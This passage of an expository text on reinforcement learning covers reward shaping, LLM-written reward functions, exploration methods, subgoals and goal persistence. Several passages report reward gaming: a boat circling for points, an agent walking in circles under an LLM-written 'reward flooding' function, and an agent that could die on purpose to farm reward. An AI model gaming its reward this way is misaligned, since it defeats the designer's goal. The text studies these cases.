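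Both arguments are sound, but they assume different learners. An agent that finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives can't benefit from a distorted reward, because the true reward already leads it to the best result. But a distorted reward can help a weaker agent. In the corridor, an agent that chooses each step by coin toss has a 27% chance of reaching the reward of 20 at least once in ten attempts, so a bonus for each correct step could make a large difference.

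The other consideration is whether the agent can keep collecting the bonus without pursuing the goal. Hunger fades as an animal eats, which limits how much reward it can get from eating alone. A taste for sugar was probably useful when sugar was scarce, but where sugar is cheap and easy to keep eating, the same taste leads many people to eat more than is good for them.

The learner can also change. A boat that steers badly might never find the lagoon, or might mistime its circle, and points for targets would then help it learn the course. As the boat improves, it becomes more likely to discover the loop. The same extra reward can therefore be harmless when the designer first tests it and harmful after more training.

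### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as code, which makes it easy to add intermediate rewards to a task. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of each task and had it write extra rewards, then trained agents with PPO for 3,000 attempts. In a second version, the model could revise its code up to three times. Before each revision, it received the results of a 500-attempt trial run and warnings about likely faults. The rewards did not have to follow the potential formula. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for six of the nine grid tasks.

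| Task | No extra reward | Model's first version | Model's revised version | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

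In the DoorKey tasks, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On the larger grid, it almost always failed without extra rewards but succeeded with them. Training for 4,500 attempts without them raised the success rate only to 4.7%. This is what Singh, Lewis and Barto would expect of a learner with a limited budget. On the small grid, the agent learned well from the final reward alone, and the model's first version of the extra rewards made it less reliable. In LavaGap and FourRooms, no extra reward improved on the original one.

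One failure closely resembles the boat's. For the larger DoorKey grid, the model wrote a function that gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward but reaching the goal in only about 5% of attempts. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common fault was misunderstanding, such as code that mixed up the action numbers. Less often, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

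The quality of the reward function's code mattered far more than luck in training. Wang and colleagues trained agents on the larger DoorKey grid using five reward functions, with five random seeds each. They attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward function, although with so few functions the uncertainty interval runs from 66% to 100%.

Revision seems to have helped mainly because the model received a description of common faults. When the model got only the success rate, the average reward and a request to improve the code, agents succeeded in 68.6% of attempts on the larger DoorKey grid and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common faults raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. Warnings specific to the function being revised raised them to 97.6% and 86.7%, but this last gain may have been due to chance.

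The system's automatic warning of a possible flooded reward also caused trouble. It appeared when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, which can also happen when an agent is partway through learning a long task. In a small test with three runs per setting, switching off this warning raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero and the warning appeared after every trial. The model responded by removing useful parts of its reward.

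Better instructions reduced the need for revision. Wang and colleagues gave three models a full description of the task's actions and data, and the list of common faults, from the start. With first versions from Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5, agents succeeded in 91.1% of attempts on the larger DoorKey grid and 84.2% in KeyCorridor, and revision raised both to 99.9%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the DoorKey figure was already 99.5% before revision. Revision lowered Haiku's KeyCorridor figure from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences between first and revised versions (three models on two tasks) remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

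## Exploring past costs and stretches without reward

A designer who can't find a safe intermediate reward can leave the task unchanged and improve how the agent explores. In a stretch without reward, the agent learns nothing until it finds the goal. Penalties along the way are worse, because each time the agent stops short of the goal, it learns to avoid going further. It then stops trying, so it never gets the evidence that would correct it.

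### How a cost ends the search

Suppose we remove the lure and the penalties from the corridor, so that the 20 is the only reward. The agent uses Q-learning with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 1 and initial estimates of 0. It always takes the action with the higher estimate and tosses a coin when the estimates are equal. Until it finds the 20, every estimate stays at 0 and it moves at random, so it learns the whole route in 62 attempts on average, like the earlier coin-tosser.

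Now we put back the penalty of 1 for each of the first four steps. The first time the agent goes right at S0, its estimate for that step falls to −1, while its estimate for going left stays at 0. It therefore goes left in every later attempt, even if that first walk reached the reward of 20 and raised the estimate at S4.

Occasional random actions help very little. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time, it goes right only 5% of the time in states where it has learned that going right costs 1. Once it has learned this in the first four states, it reaches the reward of 20 about once in 320,000 attempts. An agent that chose every action by tossing a coin would reach it 10,000 times as often.

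People and organisations can fall into the same trap, which Denrell and March (2001) called the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March proposed that resistance to risk and change, which we often put down to temperament, can come from learning itself, because learners repeat what has worked and so get little information about anything else.

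The effect depends on an asymmetry that Denrell describes in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A diner who overrates a restaurant after one lucky meal goes back and discovers her mistake, but a diner who underrates it after an unlucky meal stays away and keeps her mistaken belief. Denrell extends the argument to learners who try the option less often rather than avoiding it altogether. In the corridor, the effect occurs even without bad luck, because the −1 is an accurate record of what happens when the agent takes one step and turns back.

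### Assuming the best

The simplest remedy is to start with estimates that are too high. Suppose every estimate in the original corridor, with its lure and penalties, starts at 20. Going right at S0 lowers that estimate to −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, and going left lowers the other to 1. The agent tries each of the five exits at most once, because it learns an exit's value from one try and the estimates for going right never fall below their true values. It therefore reaches the reward of 20 by its sixth attempt at the latest. However, the starting estimates must be high enough to outweigh the penalties. If they start at 2, one step to the right lowers that estimate to 0.8, which is less than the 1 for going left, so the agent settles on going left.

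*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* uses its deep-sea task to compare optimism with other ways of exploring. In the full version, a chest is equally likely to contain treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. In a grid with N rows, each step right on the direct route to the chest carries a penalty of 0.01/N. An agent that acts only on its best guess expects the chest to be worth 0, so even this small penalty may keep it away for ever. If it also takes random actions, it needs about 2^N attempts to reach the chest.

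Looking for information doesn't help if the agent looks only one step ahead. Once it knows which action means "right" at the start, it loses reward by taking that action again and learns nothing new from it. It needs deep exploration, the paper's term for accepting losses over several steps to reach a place where it can learn something. An optimistic agent does this by assuming that the chest contains treasure until it sees otherwise. It goes right wherever it knows how, learns the correct action in at least one more cell per attempt, and needs at most N attempts.

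Sampling works nearly as well. Before each attempt, the agent draws one possibility at random from those that fit its experience, then acts for the whole attempt as if that possibility were true. The treasure exists in about half of the possibilities it draws, so it needs about 2N attempts.

Optimism is harder to maintain in a neural network, because a network trained only on zeros may predict zero everywhere. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) trained 20 networks side by side and added to each one's output a different random function that training could not change. The 20 sums converge for states the agent has visited but differ for unvisited states, where some are usually high enough to justify a visit despite the cost. The agent picks one network at random for each attempt and acts greedily on its values.

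The team tested this on deep-sea grids with up to 60 rows, where the chest always held treasure and every policy but one earned zero or less. The number of attempts needed grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows. The same set of networks without the random functions failed on the larger grids. In another test, a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Moving the cart brought a penalty of 0.1, and the only reward came when the pole was upright and centred. None of the three comparison methods ever earned a positive reward. A later method, from *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021), combines sampling with optimism by making several randomly disturbed estimates and using the highest.

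### Rewarding novelty

A curiosity bonus, or novelty bonus, is another remedy. If the agent can count its visits to each state, the bonus can shrink with the count n, for example as 1/√n. In the corridor, a bonus of 3/√n for entering a state gives the first step right a score of −1 + 3 = 2, which is better than the lure. On the fourth visit to S1 the bonus is 1.5 and the same step scores 0.5, so the bonus offsets the penalty only temporarily.

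Counting visits doesn't work in a video game, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. One substitute is to have a network predict the next screen and use its error as the exploration bonus, since the error is large in unfamiliar places. A well-known flaw of this method is the noisy-TV problem. An agent in front of a television showing random static can never predict the next image, so it keeps receiving the bonus and stays there.

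Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided this by changing what the network predicts. They passed each screen through a second network with fixed random weights and trained the first network to reproduce the second's output. That output depends only on the current screen, so chance in what happens next no longer adds to the error. The remaining error comes mainly from having seen few similar screens. The method doesn't help if new screens keep appearing, as on a television with an endless supply of different films.

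The usual test was *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that the player must climb down a ladder, make two jumps, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a key, which gives the first reward. DQN with occasional random actions scored 0 after 200 million frames. Burda and colleagues' agent found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms using only the novelty bonus, and one run found 21. It picked up keys because they opened doors to new rooms. With the game's score added, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

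### Returning before exploring

Even with novelty bonuses, no agent scored above zero on *Pitfall* under the standard test conditions. The game has only 32 positive rewards, spread over 255 rooms, and many actions have small penalties. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier agents without a novelty bonus learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start, which is the corridor agent's mistake on a larger scale.

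The team suspected two weaknesses in these bonuses. The first, which they called detachment, is that an agent may use up the novelty on the way to a promising area, drift elsewhere, and then have no bonus left to draw it back. The second, derailment, arises because agents usually explore by adding random actions to everything they do. If reaching a distant room takes hundreds of precise moves, these random actions will usually stop the agent from getting back there.

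Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of places and the routes to them. It starts with only the opening position and then repeats a simple cycle:

1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring those it has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new.
2. Return there without any random actions, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Take 100 random actions.
4. Add every new place to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one scores higher, or is shorter with the same score.

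The program shrinks the screen to a grey image of 11 × 8 pixels and treats a place as new if it hasn't stored that image before. It uses the score to choose between two routes to the same place, but it adds a new place to the archive however many points the agent lost on the way, so penalties do little harm.

The stored routes work only if the game plays out the same way every time. A second stage therefore trains a network under random disturbances, first from a point near the end of a successful route and then from earlier and earlier points. Each time the starting point moves back, the network can already finish from the previous one, so it never has to learn the whole stretch without reward at once.

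The next table gives average scores from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020). In the last column, the program told places apart by details such as the room number and the player's position instead of by the shrunken image.

| Game | Best earlier method | Average human | Go-Explore, image only | Go-Explore, added knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
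| *Pitfall* | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

The maximum score in *Pitfall* is 112,000, and the human record for *Montezuma's Revenge* was 1.2 million. The team also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count-based novelty bonus, even though it distinguished places in the same way as Go-Explore and had 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration stage. Go-Explore's final policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

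Restoring a saved state is a large advantage that a real robot doesn't have. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that follows a learned policy to return to earlier states instead of restoring them.

These games are no longer an open challenge, and later researchers have mostly used *Montezuma's Revenge* to test refinements. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) also trains the target network, which Burda and colleagues left random. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) uses random network distillation as a ready-made component in a study of what agents forget during further training. A more surprising development drops the bonus altogether.

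### One goal and no rewards

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave an agent one observation of the state it should reach, with no demonstrations, no subgoals and no reward on the way or at the end. In three tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin or insert a peg in a hole. The fourth task was to get through a spiral maze.

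| Task | Random attempts, all unsuccessful | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Block to bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The last column gives averages over five runs. Long before the first success, the robots learned to move the hand to different places, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. They also did things that had no obvious use, such as punching the lid until it flipped over. Once an agent could reach the goal reliably, it explored less. The solutions differed between runs. One robot learned to flick the block over the wall of the bin, while another lifted it and put it down gently.

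The learning rule is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. Here a pair consists of an action, taken in some state, and a state that came later in the same attempt. The agent scores each pair as

score(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

where φ and ψ are networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training raises the score when g really did follow and lowers it for states taken from elsewhere in the agent's records. After enough training, the score is the logarithm of a ratio. It compares how likely the agent is to reach g after this action with how often it reaches g in general.

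Every attempt supplies such pairs, even if it fails. A robot that swings its hand to the left and touches the box has learned how to touch the box. The agent also trains a policy to pick high-scoring actions for many goals, using states it has already reached. Earlier versions of the method collected new data by attempting a range of goals, from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues' only change was to have the agent attempt the one hard goal every time.

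They expected this to fail, since the scores for a goal that the agent has never reached should be meaningless. But it did considerably better on all four tasks than practising on a range of goals chosen by people. A standard algorithm, SAC, rarely reached any of the goals, even with a dense reward. That result is weaker evidence against dense rewards than it seems, because earlier methods had solved the same tasks with them.

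Single-goal exploration became ineffective when one large network replaced the product of φ and ψ, and performance also fell when the policy trained only on the hard goal. The agent's representation of states therefore seemed to drive the exploration, but Liu and colleagues could not say how.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025). They assume that training makes φ(s, a) match the average of ψ over the states that follow. Choosing high-scoring actions is then the same as seeking high reward, where each state's reward is its similarity to the goal, ψ(s) · ψ(g). The agent produces this reward itself, and it changes as the agent learns.

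At the start, the network has not learned to tell states apart, so it represents them all as similar to the goal. To match actions with their consequences, it has to distinguish the states the agent has visited. What these states all share with the goal doesn't help with this, so training removes it, and their similarity to the goal drops towards zero. Unvisited states still look like the goal, so the agent moves on to them. In the corridor, S1 would stop attracting the agent after a few visits, while S2 would still attract it. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful route become similar to the goal and draw the agent back. The attraction of unvisited states closely resembles the optimism of R-MAX, which treats every state as highly rewarding until evidence shows otherwise.

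Several experiments support this account. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the states the agent visited most became less similar to the goal before the first success and more similar afterwards. This agent used a table of vectors instead of a neural network, so the effect doesn't depend on having a network. But when the team replaced the vectors with a separate number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. In a maze of four rooms, they gave one patch of floor the same representation as the goal, and the agent often made a detour to it even when it went on to reach the real goal.

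The theory covers a slightly different version of the algorithm, in which all the vectors have the same length. It also assumes that the goal's representation stays fixed while the agent explores, and it doesn't guarantee how fast the agent will learn. An unreachable goal may also lead to poor exploration. In one of Liu and colleagues' mazes, the agent headed for an impossible goal, got stuck and left many places unvisited.

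Still, the result refutes the strong version of the common claim, that an agent can't learn a long task without intermediate rewards from a designer. The experiments don't test whether the agent can handle costs, because the learning rule doesn't include them. In the corridor, an agent told to reach the far end would ignore the penalties and keep walking even if the final reward were only 3. It would finish with a total of −1 when it could have had 1.

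### When going on is a mistake

Failure did no lasting harm to any of these agents, because a game restarts and a simulated arm returns to its starting position. Burda and colleagues therefore let the value of novelty carry over from one game to the next. They reasoned that a curious player who dies while trying to reach a secret room loses little except the time it takes to play back to that point. They did not do the same with the game's own score, because an agent might then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

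Outside a game, exploring may do real harm. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors and loses reward when it damages itself. It may learn not to explore, because at first exploring is much more likely to damage it than to find anyone. They treat this as a misleading reward. But if there is nobody to find, the robot is right not to explore. Early on, it would have repeated losses and no success whether or not there were survivors.

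Suppose the corridor's last step always gives 20 with probability p, and otherwise always gives 0. The agent will make n attempts, and we ignore discounting. It can take the 1 every time, or walk to the end once and then decide. If the 20 is there, the agent gets 16 on every attempt. If not, it loses 4 on the first attempt and takes the 1 on the rest. Walking to the end once is worthwhile if p is greater than 1/(3n + 1).

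Now suppose an agent that finds no reward at the end is trapped there, so it also loses all its remaining attempts. Looking is then worthwhile only if p is greater than (n + 4)/(16n + 4).

| Attempts available | Lowest p worth the walk, if the agent can return | Lowest p worth the walk, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 6.5% |

If the agent can return, each remaining attempt adds to the discovery's value, so with many attempts even a small p justifies the walk. If the agent can't return, p has to be above one in sixteen however many attempts remain. If being trapped also destroyed equipment worth 1,000, an agent with 100 attempts would need p to be above 42%.

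To tell an investment from a loss, an agent therefore has to know how likely the reward is, how large it is, how much the agent will lose on the way, how often it can use what it finds and whether it can recover from failure. In principle, it could weigh all of this before every action, but *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* notes that the computation grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Practical methods take shortcuts that are safe only when failure does little harm. An optimistic agent in the corridor might try all five exits even if one were a pit. A novelty bonus has a similar defect because it favours untried actions, which include any that would destroy the agent.

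The agent can't learn which mistakes are irreversible by making them, so it needs another source of that knowledge. Bastankhah and colleagues tested one by giving every state in one room of the maze the opposite of the goal's representation. The agent avoided that room during and after training and found another route to the goal. This method requires a designer who already knows which room is dangerous. A simulator that reproduces dangers accurately can reveal ones the designer hasn't thought of, because the agent can make fatal mistakes there and start again.

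## Dividing a distant goal into subgoals and keeping to it

An agent has less to explore if it can aim at a subgoal nearer than the final goal. The subgoal doesn't have to carry a reward, as long as the agent can aim at it and tell when it has reached it. In principle, an agent could act optimally without subgoals. As Prystawski et al. (2020) point out, the best choice in decision theory is simply the series of actions with the highest expected utility in the long run. Nobody can work that out for a whole life, so a thirsty person finds a drink first and then thinks about what to do next.

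### From means-ends analysis to options

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw built this idea into the General Problem Solver, a program meant to handle many kinds of problem with one set of rules. The overview *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* lists three of these rules: transform one object into another, reduce the difference between two objects, and apply an operator (an action that changes something). The program uses a method called means-ends analysis. It compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference and looks in a table for an operator that reduces it. If that operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same method to the subgoal.

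Suppose a woman in Leeds wants to be in Lisbon. The difference between her current state and her goal is distance, which a flight would reduce. She has to be at the airport to take the flight, so getting there becomes a subgoal, even if the airport lies to the north. Means-ends analysis therefore accepts a step away from the goal when the step makes a useful action possible. An agent that greedily reduced its distance to Lisbon would not take that step. Means-ends analysis does require someone to supply the table that lists which actions reduce which differences.

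Sutton, Precup and Singh gave reinforcement learning its best-known version of the idea in 1999. An option is a skill with a starting condition, a policy and a stopping condition. For opening a door, the agent must be within reach of a closed door, it follows a policy for moving its hand, and it stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy, often called the controller, chooses among options as if each were a single action. If an option runs for k steps and ends in state s′, its Q-value is

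Q(s, option) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) · r_k + γ^k · V(s′)

Suppose the corridor agent has an option, "run", that can start anywhere from S0 to S3, always goes right and stops at S4. With γ = 0.9, running from S0 is worth −3.44 + 0.656 × 20 = 9.68. This is the same value as before because the agent takes the same steps, but it now learns the value in two passes instead of five. In the first pass it collects the 20 and corrects its estimate at S4, and in the second it runs again and corrects its estimate at S0. The option also makes the 20 easier to find. If the agent picks at random among left, right and run, and tosses a coin at S4, about one attempt in four succeeds, compared with one in 32 without the option.

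This works because somebody chose a good option. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric (2017) that splits the loss of an agent with options into two parts. The first is what the agent loses while learning which options to use, which is usually less than an ordinary agent loses because there are fewer decisions to learn. The second is the gap between the best possible policy and the best policy the options allow. If the corridor agent could only leave at once or go right twice and turn back, it would never do better than 1 out of a possible 16, however long it practised.

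### What the division saves

Twenty choices between two actions can be made in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. If we divide the choices into four pieces of five, each piece has 2^5 = 32 variants. An agent that can check each piece separately needs to try at most 4 × 32 = 128 variants. In general, dividing T steps, with A actions available at each step, into k equal pieces reduces the search from A^T to k · A^(T/k).

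The saving comes entirely from the checks. Without them, the agent could not discard 31 of the 32 variants of the first five steps. It would have to combine all 32 with every variant of the later steps, which again gives 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 = 1,048,576 combinations. The lock with twenty switches allows no such checks. The agent could adopt "the first five switches are right" as a subgoal, but it could not tell when it had reached it.

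The calculation also takes for granted that the pieces don't interfere with one another and that the subgoals lie on a good route.

A puzzle with three blocks shows how subgoals can interfere. Blocks A and B stand on the table, and C stands on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The two obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C". A planner that begins with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it then has to take A off again, which undoes the first subgoal, so it needs five moves in all. Beginning with "B on C" takes seven moves, because it buries A under both other blocks. The best plan takes three. It starts on "A on B" by moving C to the table, switches to the other subgoal and puts B on C, then returns to the first and puts A on B. A planner that finishes each subgoal before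 starting the next cannot find this plan. The puzzle is called the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, who described it in the 1970s.

### Arriving in the wrong state

Interference can be less visible, because a subgoal usually describes only part of a state. A car may reach the right position while facing the wrong way for the next turn. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) measured the harm this does. An expert planner supplied chains of feasible subgoals, each a position to reach, and the agents differed in how much of the chain they could see. The table gives average success rates at the end of 50 training runs.

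| Task | Final goal only | Next subgoal only | Next two subgoals | Next subgoal and final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a car through a hallway | 86% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Roll a ball through a maze | 2% | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Move a cart while balancing a pole | 93% | 99% | 99% | 78% |
| Walk a humanoid robot to a point | 0% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

The car moved at a fixed speed and stayed stuck if it hit a wall. When it was given only its next subgoal, it couldn't prepare for the following turn and usually crashed. The humanoid reached its first subgoal with such a wide step that it lost its balance. Agents given one subgoal were often slow even when they succeeded. The ball took each corner at full speed, bounced off the walls and needed 510 steps on average, compared with 335 when it was given two subgoals. The cart braked before every subgoal because it couldn't distinguish a point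 on the way from the place where it had to stop.

Agents did no better when they could see more than two subgoals ahead. The humanoid's success rate fell to 18% with three, and the car took longer to learn. Serris and colleagues found that the value estimates became less accurate as the second goal moved further away. The agents had learned little about how the present subgoal affects distant ones, so the extra information mostly gave them more to learn, although in theory an agent that sees the whole route should do at least as well. The team did not test misleading subgoals.

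### Subgoals off the best route

People face the same difficulty in the mazes of Li and McClelland's *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making*, where the start lies behind one wall and the goal behind another. Suppose each wall is seven squares long, the start is one square above the middle of its wall, and the goal is two squares below the middle of the other. Clearing the first wall takes three steps up or five down, so anyone who treats this as a separate subgoal will go up. But the goal is six steps from the upper end of its wall and only two from the lower end. Not counting the steps across, which are the same for both routes, the upper route takes nine steps and the lower one seven.

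In an online maze experiment with 100 participants, people took both walls into account but gave more weight to the nearer one. The researchers then made the same maze the first part of a larger one. The old goal became a subgoal that everyone had to pass through, so the position of the new final goal did not affect the best first step. The final goal still influenced people's choices, and they chose more slowly and less accurately than before. Models that gave every factor some weight fitted these choices better than models that solved the subgoal in isolation.

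The most accurate participants gave the final goal the least weight, so its influence was a weakness in a maze whose parts were separate. The same influence would have helped the car in the hallway. Correa, Ho and colleagues argue in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that people divide a task by weighing the quality of the result against the effort of planning. On that view, a slightly longer route through an easy subgoal can be sensible.

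### Why hierarchy helps agents

Agents that choose their own subgoals have solved tasks on which ordinary agents made almost no progress. This may be because the controller that picks the subgoals makes fewer decisions, so rewards have to be traced back through fewer steps. It may also be easier to learn the value of "go to that corner" than the value of a force on one leg joint, or subgoals may take the agent to more useful places while it explores. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) separated these explanations on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. Every ten steps, the controller gave the robot a point to head for.

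In one experiment, an ordinary agent trained alongside a hierarchical one and took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the simple maze, provided that each update counted the rewards of several steps instead of one. An ordinary agent that used the same updates on only its own experience made no progress. The ordinary agent could therefore learn the tasks from suitable experience but couldn't collect that experience itself.

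The team then improved exploration without a hierarchy. In one version, five ordinary agents pursued the task's reward and took turns at random controlling the robot. In another, an agent that pursued the reward shared control with one that headed for random points. Each version matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Both usually did much better when an agent kept control for several steps than when control could change at every step. A random walk shows why. After 100 steps, an agent that chooses left or right at random at every step is typically about 10 squares from where it started. If it keeps each choice for 10 steps, it is typically about 32 squares away.

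Matthews and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *NetHack*, a dungeon game that takes human players tens of thousands of turns to win. The agent's task was to reveal as much of the map as possible. Its controller could mix this reward with four others (for going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience) and keep each mixture for up to 128 steps. After 40 billion steps of training, it had overtaken the ordinary agents and an earlier hierarchical agent that could follow only one reward at a time. It found one side branch of the dungeon, which players enter by going up instead of down, about twice as often as the next best agent.

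The team varied the discount factor to test whether the controller helped by reasoning over longer periods. An ordinary PPO agent improved as γ rose from 0.99 to 0.9995, which raises the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away from almost nothing to 61%, but its performance collapsed at higher values. Changing the controller's γ made little difference, and even when it was close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent beat the ordinary agent at its best. The hierarchical agent also improved as the team added rewards to the mixture, while the agent restricted to one reward at a time got worse. Matthews and colleagues therefore attribute the controller's benefit to exploration. Their evidence is less direct than that of Nachum and colleagues, because they did not train an ordinary agent on the hierarchical agent's experience. The lower-level policy also kept a γ of 0.999 throughout, so the agent as a whole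 always gave weight to distant rewards.

Both studies suggest that subgoals mainly help agents that have never been to S4, but neither rules out other benefits. Serris and colleagues point out that a four-legged robot is so stable that its exact posture at a subgoal hardly matters, so most of the problems that toppled the humanoid would not have arisen in the maze. Nachum and colleagues did not test whether skills learned on one task carry over to another, which is one of the main reasons for having them.

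### How firmly people hold to goals

Keeping to a choice for ten steps helps a robot to explore. People keep to their choices for much longer, often when something better is available. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, reviews the evidence. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz (2022), adults and children chose between two goals and saw what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep to their goal once they saw what it required, although they had not yet put anything into it. The usual explanation for persistence, the sunk-cost effect, doesn't account for this result, because it says that people carry on when they have already spent time or money that they can't recover.

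In an experiment that Holton and others published in 2024, people worked towards a chosen goal while its value and the values of the alternatives kept changing, so they sometimes should have switched. As they got closer to their goal, they paid less attention to the alternatives, and the most committed people were worst at reporting what the alternatives had looked like. They still responded when their own goal lost value. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty propose a formula for this kind of attachment, in which people value a goal partly by its momentum, which is their progress so far multiplied by the rate of progress.

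Holton and colleagues argue that such stubbornness has benefits that a laboratory task doesn't measure. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can ignore restaurants and other recipes for the rest of the day, and can ask a housemate to buy the pasta. Changing goals may also take mental effort, because different things become relevant. *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias* tests whether this effort contributes to persistence.

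Commitment may also protect people from temptation. Many people discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward loses most of its value over the first part of a delay. Suppose someone values a reward of size A that is d days away at A/(1 + d), and can have 5 on day 10 or 10 on day 13. Today these are worth 0.45 and 0.71, so she plans to wait. On day 10 they are worth 5 and 2.5, and she takes the smaller one unless something stops her from reconsidering. An agent with a constant discount factor would keep to the plan, because the ratio between the two values doesn't change as the rewards get closer. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later reward is always worth 1.46 times as much as the earlier one.

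The remaining benefit is that a chosen goal seems to generate its own intermediate rewards, which can keep a person going for a long time without any others. A child who decides to build a tower of blocks enjoys each block that stays up, although nobody pays for it and the child may knock the tower down a minute later. Adults who join a football match to get some exercise soon start trying to score. The danger is that a player may keep trying to win after the game has stopped doing him any good, and designers face the same danger when they reward a means.

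The experiments provide stronger evidence that people commit themselves than evidence of why they do. On temptation, for example, Holton and colleagues cite a study in which reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a tempting word such as "basketball". This is only weak evidence that commitment helps people finish an evening's work.

### Intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman defended a similar view in 1987. On his account, an intention is more than a strong desire. It controls what a person does unless something interrupts it, and reconsidering it takes more evidence than forming it did. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* uses this account to criticise models of the mind based on reinforcement learning, in which every decision concerns the next action. Its example is an unpleasant job due by Friday. Each day from Monday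 to Thursday, it is tempting to put the job off for one more day, yet people can decide in advance to do it early in the week and then do it. The paper argues that a model which only compares the rewards of acting now and acting later can't explain this.

Options arguably already work somewhat like intentions, because once an option has started, the controller makes no new choice until the stopping condition is met. This explains why an agent finishes what it has begun, but not why it would begin an unpleasant job on Monday if it could begin on Tuesday.

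### When to reconsider

Continuing can be correct even when it looks stubborn. Suppose the corridor agent has reached S2 when it learns that the final reward has fallen from 20 to 4. Without discounting, going on brings a further penalty of 2 and a reward of 4, so it should go on. If it had known this at S0, it should have taken the 1 instead, since the whole walk would earn 4 − 4 = 0. For any final reward between 2 and 5, the agent is right to finish a walk that it would have been wrong to start, because less of the penalty is still ahead. What it has already lost doesn't affect the decision. If the final reward falls below 2, the agent should stop, but one that never reconsiders will go on.

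Reconsidering has a price too. Take a corridor of 100 steps, each with a penalty of 1, and a final reward large enough to justify the walk. At each step there is a 1% chance that the reward disappears for good, and finding out whether it is still there costs 0.5. An agent that checks after every step loses 31.5 points on average, all of it on checks. One that never checks loses 36.6 by walking towards nothing. One that checks every ten steps loses only 6.0 in checks and wasted steps together. If a check costs c and the reward disappears with probability h per step, the best interval is roughly

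m = √(2c/h)

steps. When the world changes four times as often, the agent should check twice as often.

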